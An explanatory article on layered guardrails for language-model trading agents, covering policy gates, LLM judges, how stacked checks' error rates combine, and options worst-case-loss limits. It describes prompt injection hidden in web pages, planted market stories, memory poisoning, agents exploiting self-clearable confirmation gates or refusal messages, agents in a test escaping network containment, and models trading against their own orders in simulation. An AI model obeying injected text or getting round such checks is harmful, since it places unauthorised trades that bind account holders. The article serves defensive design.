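# Layered guardrails for language-model agents that place financial trades

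## How a language-model agent places an order, and where checks can sit

A trading agent is a program in which a large language model reads information, calls outside software and can place orders in a financial market, either on its own or after a person approves them. Layered guardrails are checks that developers put at several points around the model, in the hope that one will catch a bad order that another misses. They are needed because a language model may act on any text it reads, including text written by a stranger, and a filled order binds the account holder even if the model placed it because of a misunderstanding.

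Automated trading programs existed long before language models, but they followed fixed rules. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents that handle money, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for systems that hold assets or payment credentials, plan and execute transactions, interact with outside systems, and don't need human approval for each transaction. They define four levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the model only advises. At Level 1, it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2, it can take a broad range of actions, and people review it periodically. At Level 3, people only set goals and constraints. "Trading agent" is a broader term because it also covers systems in which a person confirms every order, which Mao and colleagues call co-pilots.

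### From a sentence to an order

The agent works in a loop that *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes as observe, reason, act. The surrounding code fetches text and numbers, and the model writes out what to do next. The code then does it and adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from). In the simulated market of *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of compliance controls for trading agents, the loop runs once every 60 seconds. Each time, the model receives the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejection, and returns new orders as structured text.

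To place an order, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names an outside program and supplies its parameters. Ordinary software, rather than the model, sends the request to the broker. Most trading agents reach their brokers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, the agent's software first requests a list of tools from a server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts. The model picks a tool, the software sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

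An order has only a few fields. Alpaca, a US broker whose customers trade through software, publishes an MCP server with a tool for placing stock orders. The *Place Stock Order* page in Glama's directory of MCP servers lists the tool's parameters: the stock's symbol, the side (buy or sell), the quantity, the order type, how long the order stays live, and a price if the type needs one. The order type matters because, according to Alpaca's *Placing Orders*, a market order fills almost at once at whatever price is available, while a limit order to buy fills only at the stated price or lower.

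Suppose a customer types: "put up to $2,000 into X if it falls below $50, no margin". Margin is money that the broker lends. X drops to $49. Forty shares cost $1,960 and forty-one would cost $2,009, so the agent should send something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "place_stock_order",
  "arguments": {
    "symbol": "X",
    "side": "buy",
    "qty": "40",
    "type": "limit",
    "limit_price": "49.00",
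    "time_in_force": "day"
  }
}
```

The tool can take the $2,000 as a dollar amount, but only for market orders that last the day, as Glama notes. To cap the price, the agent has to work out a share count, and the model does the division. If it adds a zero, it orders 400 shares instead of 40, for $19,600. If it puts 2000 in the share field by mistake, it orders $98,000 of stock. Mao and colleagues list such slips, in unit conversion and encoding, among the ways an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction.

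The sentence also contains a condition, which the model doesn't have to monitor. In *AllPath* (2026), an account of a trading agent in actual use, a scheduler written in plain code checks price rules against live quotes every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours. When a rule fires, the order either passes through a risk gate and executes, or joins a queue for human approval along with the trigger price, the text of the rule and the stated intent. Each rule fires once and stays inactive until a person re-arms it. The scheduler could miss a dip in X to $49 if the price recovered between two checks. A limit order left open at the broker would catch the dip, also without using a model.

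### The four checks

Input screening checks material before it reaches the model. It covers the customer's message and, in a thorough design, every news item, document and tool result that enters the context. It can pass the material on, strip part of it, or stop the run. Because no order exists yet, even a perfect screen cannot catch a mistake the model later makes in the order, such as an extra zero.

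Where a check sits affects what it can catch. *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, explains that input guardrails run only on the initial user input, and only for the first agent in a chain. They don't screen an article about X that the agent fetches later, so the developer has to attach a separate check to the tool that fetches it. By default, the input check also runs in parallel with the model to save time, so the agent may already have used its tools when the check flags a problem. A developer can make the agent wait for the check, but this adds delay. The default is harmless for a homework helper, but it could let an agent with a brokerage account place an order before the check finishes.

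The intent check runs after the model proposes an action and before anything executes. It compares the proposed tool call with the customer's request and tests whether the call follows from the request. OpenAI offers a check of this kind that runs before and after each tool call. Developers often use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to evaluate another agent's action. The judge can detect a mismatch between the request and the order, such as an order for 400 shares at $49 when the customer said "up to $2,000". It cannot independently verify the $49 quote or the news behind the trade. Giving it more material may not help, because the text that misled the agent may also mislead the judge. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in advice written for cybersecurity work, recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

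The order then goes to the policy gate, which is code outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates orders by fixed rules. In the example, the main rule is that quantity times limit price must not exceed $2,000. An order for 40 shares at $49 totals $1,960 and passes, but the gate stops an order for 400 shares, which totals $19,600, whatever reasons the model gives. The rule works only if the $2,000 cap was entered correctly. If the model that writes the orders also sets the cap from the customer's instruction, one misreading can make both the order and the cap wrong.

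The "no margin" rule can also be enforced outside the model. The documentation of py-alpaca-api, a third-party program for working with Alpaca accounts, lists account settings for the maximum margin multiplier and for a ban on short selling. The broker also checks each order against the account's buying power. Alpaca gives the example of an account with $10,000 of buying power and an open order for $3,000, where it would reject a further order for $8,000. This check doesn't enforce the customer's $2,000 cap, because the broker has no record of the cap and an account holding $25,000 in cash has ample buying power for 400 shares of X.

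A cap on each order is also weaker than a cap on the instruction. Two orders for 40 shares each pass the rule separately but cost $3,920 together. This can happen without any bad reasoning if the connection drops and the agent, having received no confirmation, sends the order again. *Orders & Order Types*, a developer page from another US broker, tastytrade, warns that its interface does not detect such duplicates and tells developers to attach their own identifier to each order. MCP itself keeps no session linking one call to the next, so the gate needs its own running total of what the agent has spent under each instruction. Even with that total, the gate can check only the order and the account, not the agent's reason for buying.

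The last check is usually called an "output filter", a name that covers two different jobs. The first is screening the text that the agent writes to the customer, for instance for private data or improper promises. The second is validating the structured order by checking that it parses, has all the required fields, and includes a limit price if it is a limit order. Order validation has to run before the order is sent, so in practice it sits next to the policy gate, often in the same code. It catches a missing price or a misspelt side, but by itself it does not catch the extra zero, because 400 is a well-formed quantity.

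The text screen runs after the agent has finished its work. In OpenAI's toolkit, output guardrails apply only to the final output of the last agent. Suppose the order for 400 shares has gone through and the agent writes a message reporting that it has bought $19,600 of X. If the screen correctly detects a problem and blocks the message, the customer owns the shares but has not been told. The screen cannot recall the order, and a request to cancel works only on any part that has not yet filled. OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect", which in trading is the tool that places the order.

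Some papers use these terms differently. Mao and colleagues call "output validation" the most robust single defence, but they mean checking a proposed transaction against policy before execution, which is what a policy gate does. Their ranking is a judgement based on a literature review rather than measurements, and it is not evidence for filtering the agent's prose.

### Blocking, asking and answering back

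Besides allowing or blocking an order, a check can pause the run and ask a person to decide. In *AllPath*, the chat agent can propose an order, which joins the approval queue, but it cannot place orders or approve anything, including its own proposals. The tastytrade MCP server, as Wang and Saxena describe it, requires a token from a dry run before it accepts a live order, but the same agent requests the token and redeems it within 60 seconds. This is an agent-clearable gate, a confirmation step that the agent can satisfy itself. It may still help an honest agent notice that its order would cost ten times too much. It does not stop an agent that intends to send the order, for whatever reason, because that agent can make two calls instead of one.

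Human approval also has limits, because the approver can't tell from the ticket where the agent got its view of an asset. A ticket that reads "buy 40 X at $49" looks just like what the customer asked for. The problem is worse for options, because the numbers used to justify a trade come from pricing models. Wang and Saxena point out that nobody can check a claim about implied volatility (the size of price swings that an option's price implies) by looking at a price chart.

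The last option is to refuse the call and tell the agent why. Under MCP, a server can return an execution error with an explanation, and the standard recommends passing it to the model so that the model can correct itself. An agent that had added an extra zero to an order for 40 shares would read that the order exceeds $2,000 and send the correct number. OpenAI's tool-level checks refuse with an explanation by default, but can be set to halt the run instead. Explanations help with honest mistakes, but an agent under someone else's influence could use them to find the largest order that the gate will pass. A second or third refusal in a row is therefore probably a good reason to stop and call a person.

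### Three sources of bad orders

An agent can place bad orders even when no attacker is involved. *TradeGauntlet* tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, on legitimate trading tasks in sessions of 720 simulated seconds. With no gate in place, Sonnet traded against its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions, and Haiku did so in 3 of 240. Compliance departments look for such trades because they can create a false impression of activity in a stock. When Sonnet's task included a reminder, it traded against itself in 2 of 30 sessions. Thirty sessions in a simulator are weak evidence for any particular rate, but they show that a capable model with a legitimate task will sometimes trade against itself.

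A second source is prompt injection, text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads. For example, a web page about X might include, in type too small for people to read, an instruction to ignore earlier limits and buy 400 shares. Mao and colleagues observe that attackers in finance have a direct motive, because they can profit from the trades they induce. Mao and colleagues also trace this kind of text through social media posts, the names and memos attached to blockchain tokens, and messages from other agents. Every check can help here. The screen can look for the instruction, the judge can compare the order with the request, and the gate can multiply the number of shares by the price to get the order's value.

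Information injection is harder to catch because the planted or slanted content shifts the agent's decision without containing any instruction. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who writes material that reads as ordinary market commentary and leads the agent to place a legal order that passes any spending limit or dry run the system has. The content may even be accurate. For example, an options agent that reads an accurate statement that the protective half of a position seldom pays out may drop that half, which removes the limit on its losses.

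The customer in the example left this sort of opening with the words "up to". Suppose a cautious agent would have bought 10 shares for $490, but a planted story about insiders buying X persuades it to buy 40. The story contains no command for a screen to detect, and the order matches the instruction, costs less than $2,000 and parses correctly, so it passes all four checks. The gate does limit the possible loss to $1,960. A false price is slightly different because the terms of the order can protect against it. If a corrupted feed shows $49 while X trades at $55, a market order for 40 shares would cost $2,200, but a limit order at $49 would go unfilled.

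### Rules, classifiers and broken checks

The policy gate in the example is a fixed rule. It always returns the same answer for the same order, and anyone can read it and work out what it will do. However, it can only check conditions that somebody thought to write as comparisons. Whether "put money into X" covers a fund that holds mostly X is a question about language, and for such questions developers use two kinds of learned classifier, guard models and LLM judges. Guard models are trained to sort inputs or outputs into safe and unsafe. Both kinds can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but they are sometimes wrong, and an attacker who chooses the wording has some influence over when. Such errors are a particular problem for screens in finance, where alarming language is often the news. Mao and colleagues give the example of a headline about a "crash", which an aggressive filter might remove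 as suspicious just when the agent needs it.

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than $2,000", works only if the model follows it, and, as Wang and Saxena note, it sits in the same context that the attacker writes to. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, make the same point in guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend default-deny at the tool call, meaning that a call fails unless a rule permits it, and they would send high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is. This is practitioners' advice, not an experimental result. It is consistent with *TradeGauntlet*, though, where the reminder cut Sonnet's self-trades considerably but left them in two of thirty sessions.

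A check can itself fail, for example when a guard model times out, a price is stale, or a judge returns an answer that the software cannot read. A fail-open check then lets the action through, while a fail-closed check stops it. OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. *TradeGauntlet* treats an unparseable reply as a decision to hold, so no order goes to the market. An input check that runs alongside the agent is effectively fail-open until its verdict arrives, even if it was designed to fail closed.

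Failing closed makes sense for the purchase of X, where the worst result is a missed bargain. It is less clearly right for a sale meant to cut a loss in a falling market, because blocking the sale risks a larger loss. A well-designed gate would probably treat orders that reduce exposure differently from orders that add to it.

### How to score a check

Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the harmful action is carried out. It depends heavily on what the testers count as harm. Studies of stock-trading agents have often counted flipped decisions, where a buy became a sell or the reverse. Wang and Saxena object that an options order can keep its direction but carry a far larger possible loss, so testers who count only flips would record that attack as a failure.

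Attack success rate means little without benign approval rate, the share of legitimate cases that the guarded agent completes, because a gate that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. A false positive, a legitimate item that a check flags as bad, does not always lower the benign approval rate. If the gate wrongly rejects an order and the agent rephrases it and succeeds, the case still counts as complete. The rate also drops when the agent fails a legitimate task on its own, with no check involved, so the fair comparison is with the same agent unguarded.

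False positives are a bigger problem than they first appear, because most orders are fine. If one order in 1,000 is bad, a check that catches it but also flags 5% of the good orders raises about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. Someone has to review those alarms, and a person who has approved fifty good orders may not read the next one closely.

Another possible drawback of a gate is that the agent trades less. With one of *TradeGauntlet*'s gates in place, Sonnet completed 3.2 fewer lots of two-sided fills (completed trades on both the buying and selling sides), with an interval of 1.9 to 4.3. This was a drop of about 15% from its level without the gate.

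## How the error rates of stacked checks combine

Developers usually estimate how often a stack of checks misses a bad order by multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks. Suppose three checks miss 30%, 20% and 40% of bad orders, and 1,000 bad orders arrive. The first check lets 300 through. The second misses 20% of those, or 60, and the third misses 40% of the 60, or 24. So 2.4% of the bad orders reach the market (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.024).

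The calculation is wrong if the orders that get past the first check are unusually hard to spot. The developer measured the second check's 20% miss rate on all bad orders but is applying it to the 300 that the first check missed. In the worst case, the first and third checks also miss every order that the second one misses. Then 200 of the 1,000 bad orders pass all three, and the stack catches no more than its best check would alone.

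The three miss rates alone aren't enough to determine which case holds. At most 20% of the orders can pass all three checks, because the second check lets only 20% through. The lower limit is zero. The checks stop 70%, 80% and 60%, which add up to 210%, so together they could stop everything if each caught the orders the others missed. In general, the share that passes n checks is at most the smallest miss rate, and at least the sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

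Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies them to chains of agents, finds them often too wide to be useful, and narrows them by measuring how the components fail together. The same approach works for order checks. If a developer runs the first two checks on the same bad orders and finds that 10% of them get past both, the full stack cannot pass more than 10% of those orders.

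The gap between independent and perfectly correlated failures grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together in one case in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Their example concerns techniques for making AI systems themselves safe, but the same arithmetic applies to order checks.

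Real stacks fall somewhere in between. For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that both miss:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is zero if they are independent. With miss rates of 30% and 20%, independent checks both miss 6% of the time. A modest correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles this to 11.5%. Because the two miss rates differ, the correlation cannot go above about 0.76, which gives the worst case of 20%.

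Engineers who design physical safety systems often single out a common cause, an event that defeats every barrier at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a 2026 paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a small common cause can dominate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose 5% of bad orders defeat all three checks for some shared reason, and the checks miss the rest independently at the rates above. Then about 7.3% of bad orders get through. Halving each independent miss rate lowers this only to 5.3%, because the shared 5% remains.

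### False alarms and rare bad orders

Adding checks lets fewer bad orders through but also stops more good ones, because any one check can stop an order. If three checks wrongly stop 5%, 3% and 2% of good orders independently, 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 90.3%, of good orders pass and the stack stops the other 9.7%. If the first check's false alarms include all of the other two's, the stack stops only 5% of good orders, and if no two checks flag the same good order, it stops 10%. Independence therefore helps a stack catch bad orders, but it also makes the stack stop more good ones than it would if the checks' false alarms overlapped heavily.

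Even these limits hold only if each check behaves the same in a stack as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small, older chat model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. They calculated from each safeguard's separate refusal rate that the stack would refuse 39% of the prompts if the refusals overlapped completely and 81% if they were independent. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard refused alone. Two of the safeguards changed the text the model received, which changed how it responded. An input screen that cuts passages out of a news article could similarly affect a later check.

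How much false alarms matter depends on how rare bad orders are. Suppose one order in 10,000 is bad, so a million orders contain 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. The table compares the second check alone (20% missed, 3% false alarms) with two ways of using all three checks, assuming their errors are independent.

| When an order is stopped | Bad orders stopped | Good orders stopped | Good orders stopped per bad one |
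|---|---|---|---|
| The second check flags it | 80 | 29,997 | 375 |
| Any of the three flags it | 97.6 | 96,920 | 993 |
| At least two of the three flag it | 78.8 | 3,040 | 39 |

The full stack stops nearly 1,000 good orders for each bad one. The last two checks have a worse ratio: they catch 17.6 more bad orders and stop about 66,900 more good ones, or roughly 3,800 good orders for each additional bad one. If stopping a good order costs $1 on average, these two checks are worth having only if a bad order costs more than about $3,800. If they miss every bad order that the second check misses, they catch nothing extra and still stop good orders.

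Requiring two flags looks much better in the table because it catches almost as many bad orders as the second check alone, with about a tenth of the false alarms. But this result also depends on the checks making errors independently. If they tend to flag the same unusual but legitimate orders, there will be more false alarms than the table shows. A vote is also wrong for a fixed spending limit, because an order over the limit should stop even if both other checks approve it.

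### Why checks miss the same orders

The most obvious reason for checks to fail together is that they use the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents working in sequence on a total of 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using two different models reduced this overlap, but using models from different companies did not reduce it further. The study measured task failures rather than missed bad orders, and it is a preprint by independent researchers.

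The closest test of actual checks is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which ran a set of fixed rules and four LLM judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, about the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplication predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies gave no clear benefit here either.

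Yang also found that a check's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, but the study tested actions such as cloud and database commands rather than trades, nobody adapted attacks to the checks, and the data were too limited to establish that rules and judges fail independently. The rules missed 52.9% of an unfamiliar set of cases, so any independence was of limited use there.

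Using a judge from a different company helps less than one might hope because language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. For trading, forecasting errors may matter more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while forecasters in human crowds typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are old now, but a planted story about X that misleads the agent may well mislead a second company's judge for the same reasons.

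Checks can also fail together without sharing anything, because some bad orders are harder to recognise. Suppose half of all bad orders are easy and each of three checks misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 50%. Suppose also that the checks fail independently within each half. Each check then misses 30% of bad orders overall. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of 2.7%, but 0.1% of the easy orders and 12.5% of the hard ones actually pass all three checks, which averages 6.3%. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

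Shared inputs can also cause checks to fail together. If the screen, the agent and the judge all read the same planted article, their errors are not independent. The article may also affect later sessions. Mao and colleagues describe attacks that write false lessons into an agent's long-term memory, where the agent and any check that uses the same memory can retrieve them weeks later.

An incorrect price can cause even a fixed rule to approve an order it should block. Suppose the price feed misplaces a decimal point and shows X at $4.90 instead of $49. The agent sends a market order for 400 shares. The judge calculates the total as $1,960, which is within the customer's $2,000, and approves. The policy gate does the same calculation with the same price and lets the order through. The order fills at $49 and costs $19,600. Both checks calculated correctly from the wrong price, and a third check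 using the same feed would not have helped. A gate that took its price from a second source would have stopped the order.

### Attacks that go around a check

Mao and colleagues looked for this kind of problem systematically. They listed the main layers of a financial agent, such as reasoning, tools, key custody and trade settlement. For each pair, they asked whether a compromise of one layer could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's own defences. They identified 12 cross-layer attack paths.

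Three cases show why an average miss rate can mislead. In the first, a tool returns false data and the agent reasons correctly from it. An intent check is unlikely to catch this, because the order follows from the request and the data. In the second, a tool changes the order after the agent has decided on it. A judge that ran before the change approved a different order from the one the broker received, so its accuracy is irrelevant. The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact order sent, so that any change invalidates it. In the third, somebody shifts a data feed slightly over days or weeks. Each trade looks normal, and only a check that follows the position over time can find the drift.

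The evidence for the 12 paths is uneven. Mao and colleagues consider injected instructions, false tool data, altered transactions and compromised plug-ins the most immediate risks. They call two other paths speculative, including one in which a hidden flaw in the model defeats a spending check. They also warn that many agents built on similar models may react to the same false story in the same way. No stack of checks around a single agent can solve this problem, because each order can be within its own customer's limits while the orders together move the price.

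Multiplying error rates is even less useful against an attacker who knows the stack, because the attacker doesn't choose orders at random. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a six-part stack as a whole and succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with the 47% predicted from results for the separate parts. One filter stopped every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 29 attempts succeeds is better than even.

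### The model as an untrusted component

Standard practice in computer security is to avoid relying on components that an attacker may control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies this to agents. It recommends treating the model as untrusted, whether the danger comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims. Security then depends on a small set of trusted components, including a reference monitor, which is a program that permits or rejects each action under an explicit policy. The system also needs complete mediation, which means that no action can reach the outside world without going through the monitor.

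For a trading agent, the policy gate is the reference monitor. Complete mediation means that the gate, not the agent, holds the brokerage account's credentials, and that the gate covers every way to place or change an order. If it checks new orders but not amendments, an agent can place an order for 40 shares and then change it to 400. The paper describes a similar gap in a coding agent that asked for human approval before running many network commands but mistakenly exempted one, which an attacker could use to send out secret keys.

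The paper rejects an LLM judge as the final gate for two reasons. Nobody can state precisely which actions the judge will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy, and an attacker can write text aimed at the judge as well as at the agent. Its reasoning seems right for limits that code can express. A correctly coded gate stops every order over a $2,000 limit, however the attacker words the article, as long as the gate uses an accurate price. But it lets through every bad order within the limit, so it should not be multiplied in with the other checks as if it missed, say, 20% of all bad orders.

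One objection is that fixed controls also fail against capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the containment had never achieved complete mediation, because the agents got out through a shared software service that could make internet requests for them. That explanation is fair, but it also shows how hard complete mediation is in a large system. A brokerage interface with a handful of order functions should be easier to cover. A more basic difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that someone has to translate the customer's words into the policy, and there is still no reliable way to prove that the translation is right.

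The paper objects to relying on learned checks alone, but accepts that they can substantially reduce successful attacks. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that controls at the moment of action cannot fully undo poisoned inputs. The planted story that leads the agent to buy 40 shares of X instead of 10 breaks no spending rule, so only a check that interprets text could catch it.

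It therefore makes sense to run such a check early, with the fixed limits after it. Instead of blocking orders, the check could remove a suspicious article from the agent's context or lower the amount the agent may spend before asking the customer. Given the false-alarm rates above, this is probably better than blocking, because a false alarm would then lead to a question or a smaller purchase rather than a refused order.

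## Order limits that code can compute or prove

A policy gate usually needs only simple arithmetic to check share orders. For options, it must calculate the most a position can lose. One proposal would have software prove mathematically that every order complies with a firm's written rules.

### Lists, caps and running totals

The gate first checks each order against lists of permitted symbols and order types, and blocks anything not listed. Blocking by default matters most when something changes. For example, if the broker adds cryptocurrencies to the same order tool, the agent cannot trade them until a person adds them to the list.

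A short list of permitted symbols also limits what an attacker can gain. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, describes thieves who take over a brokerage account, sell its holdings and buy stock in a small company whose share price they are inflating. Someone who can steer a trading agent could make it place the same trades without stealing a password. If the list contains only large, heavily traded stocks, the gate blocks the purchase.

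A cap on an order's value catches an extra zero in the quantity, but it can miss an error in the price. Suppose the agent wants to sell 40 shares of X at $49 and writes a limit price of $4.90. The order's value drops to $196, which passes the cap, and the agent has agreed to accept any price down to $4.90. If X is heavily traded, the order would still sell near $49 because the exchange matches it with the best available bid, but if X is thinly traded, it might sell for far less. A price collar prevents this by rejecting orders whose limit price is too far from the current quote.

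A rate limit restricts how many orders the agent can send in a given time, which helps if the agent gets stuck in a loop. A margin limit stops it from spending borrowed money, and an exposure limit caps how much of the account it can put into one stock. For purchases of shares, most of these rules fit in a few lines:

```
check_buy(order), with the account's totals locked:
    block if order.symbol is not on the list
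    block if order.type is not "limit"
    block if order.quantity is not a positive whole number
    block if the quote is missing or over 5 seconds old
    block if order.limit_price is over 3% above the quote
    block if the agent has sent 3 orders in the last minute

    cost = order.quantity * order.limit_price
    block if cost > 2000                             # per order
    block if filled_today + reserved + cost > 5000   # per day
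    block if cost > cash - reserved                  # no margin

    reserved = reserved + cost
    send the order
```

The daily limit is necessary because ten orders can each pass the per-order cap and together spend far too much. At $1,960 each, ten orders for 40 shares of X cost $19,600, the same as one order for 400 shares, which the cap would block. With a daily limit of $5,000, the first two orders pass, for a total of $3,920. The third would bring the total to $5,880, so the gate blocks it and the seven that follow.

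The total has to include orders that have not filled yet. Otherwise, the agent could send several orders while the total still stood at zero. The gate therefore reserves the money before it sends an order. It moves the amount to `filled_today` when the order fills, or releases it if the broker confirms a cancellation or rejection. If the connection drops and no answer arrives, the reservation should stay until the gate has checked the order's status with the broker.

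Without the lock, two copies of the agent could read the same total at the same moment, each find room for one more order, and both send it. In a market that never closes, if the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend $5,000 just before the reset and another $5,000 just after. A total that covers the previous 24 hours prevents this.

### The most an order can lose

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before an expiry date. The put's seller receives a payment, called the premium, and has to buy the shares at the strike if the buyer exercises that right. If the stock has collapsed, the seller pays the strike for shares worth very little.

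Sellers often limit this risk by buying a second put with a lower strike, a combination called a bull put spread. In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys one with a $95 strike, for a net credit of $1.00 per share. Once the stock is below $95, the second put gains a dollar for every further dollar the first one loses. The worst loss is the $5 between the strikes minus the $1 credit, times 100 shares, or $400 per contract. Without the $95 put, the agent may have to pay $100 for a worthless share after receiving only $1, so the worst loss is $9,900 per contract.

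| Stock price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Both columns assume the same $1.00 credit. An agent that skipped the $95 put would also save its cost, so if that put cost $1.00, the real loss would be a little smaller, at $9,800.

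Human traders have made the same mistake on a large scale. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural gas options, which have no second position to limit the loss. In 2018, after the price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

A limit on the number of contracts can't distinguish the two positions in the table, because both orders are for one contract. A limit on spending can't either, because both orders bring money in. Extending the pseudocode above to options by multiplying the quantity by the premium would count the uncovered put as a $100 order.

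A worst-case-loss check uses the terms of the contracts. If all the options expire on the same day, a graph of the profit at expiry against the stock price consists of straight segments that bend only at the strike prices. Its lowest point must therefore be at a stock price of zero or at one of the strike prices, unless the graph keeps falling beyond the highest one, in which case the loss has no limit. This happens when an agent sells calls, which give the buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, without enough shares or purchased calls to cover them.

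So the gate only needs to calculate the result at a few prices. For the spread, it gets −$400 at zero, −$400 at $95 and +$100 at $100, so the worst loss is $400. If the customer limits the worst-case loss to $2,000, the agent can sell five of these spreads but none of the uncovered puts. The arithmetic is easy, but only four of the 22 order-placing systems in Wang and Saxena's study enforce such a limit before sending an order.

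The gate has to calculate the maximum loss itself. Some tools for options agents return a ready-made figure, and an attacker who can falsify that figure doesn't need to persuade the model of anything.

The $400 figure also holds only while the account has both puts. If the agent sends them as separate orders and only the sale fills, the account faces the larger loss. It also does if the agent later sells the $95 put while still obligated under the other. That sale closes a position and brings in cash, so it appears to reduce risk, but it raises the possible loss from $400 to nearly $9,900. A gate that relaxes its limits for orders that reduce exposure has to identify those orders by calculating the worst loss before and after each one.

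Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers compute the worst loss for the whole order and for each leg (each option in it) alone, and reject the order if any result is unlimited or above the account's cap. Taken literally, this rule would block many of the spreads it is meant to make safe, because selling the $100 put alone could lose more than a $2,000 cap allows. A more practical rule would check every position the account might hold while the spread is being opened or closed. The agent could buy the protective put first and sell the $100 put only after the purchase fills, then reverse the sequence to close the position. Alternatively, it could send both legs as a single order. One open-source agent in the study, alpaca-options-agent, does this for every spread, so it can't end up holding only the sold put.

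Even then, the $400 limit applies only at expiry, and the account may lose more afterwards. Suppose the stock closes at $97 on a Friday when both puts expire. The $95 put is worthless, but the holder of the $100 put exercises it, so the account buys 100 shares for $10,000. If the stock opens at $80 on Monday, the loss is $1,900. A gate can avoid this by requiring the agent to close the spread before trading ends on the last day.

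The check also limits the worst loss without making a loss less likely. Wang and Saxena calculate that a 30-day call bought at 80% implied volatility before a scheduled event loses money if volatility then falls to 25%, unless the stock rises by more than 8.7%. An attacker who talks up the event could lead the agent to buy the call at that inflated price. The agent might be right that the stock will rise and still lose most of the premium. The check would allow the purchase as long as the premium was under the cap.

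### Proving that an order follows the rules

Compliance staff at a large firm may write many trading rules in English, which somebody then has to turn into code. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which an AI system translates the rules and a theorem prover enforces the result. The prover is Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

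Before any trading, a compliance officer writes a rule such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, Harmonic AI's theorem-proving system, translates the rule into Lean. If Lean reports an error, Aristotle tries again until the code compiles. The protocol then stores the finished rule in a library that nobody can alter.

When the agent proposes an order, another program intercepts it before it reaches the broker. The program extracts the order's parameters, adds facts about the account, such as the available capital, and turns them into a conjecture that the order satisfies the stored rules. If the kernel verifies a proof of the conjecture, the system sends the order to the broker. Otherwise, the system blocks the order and records the failed step, and a language model translates that record into plain English for auditors.

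For a firm with $20,000 available, the rule and the claim about an order for 40 shares at $49 might look like this in Lean:

```lean
def allowed (quantity price capital : Nat) : Prop :=
  quantity * price * 10 ≤ capital

example : allowed 40 49 20000 := by
  unfold allowed; decide
```

Lean accepts the proof for 40 shares because 40 × 49 × 10 is 19,600, which is within the limit. For 41 shares the product is 20,090, which is over the limit, so no proof exists and the order is blocked.

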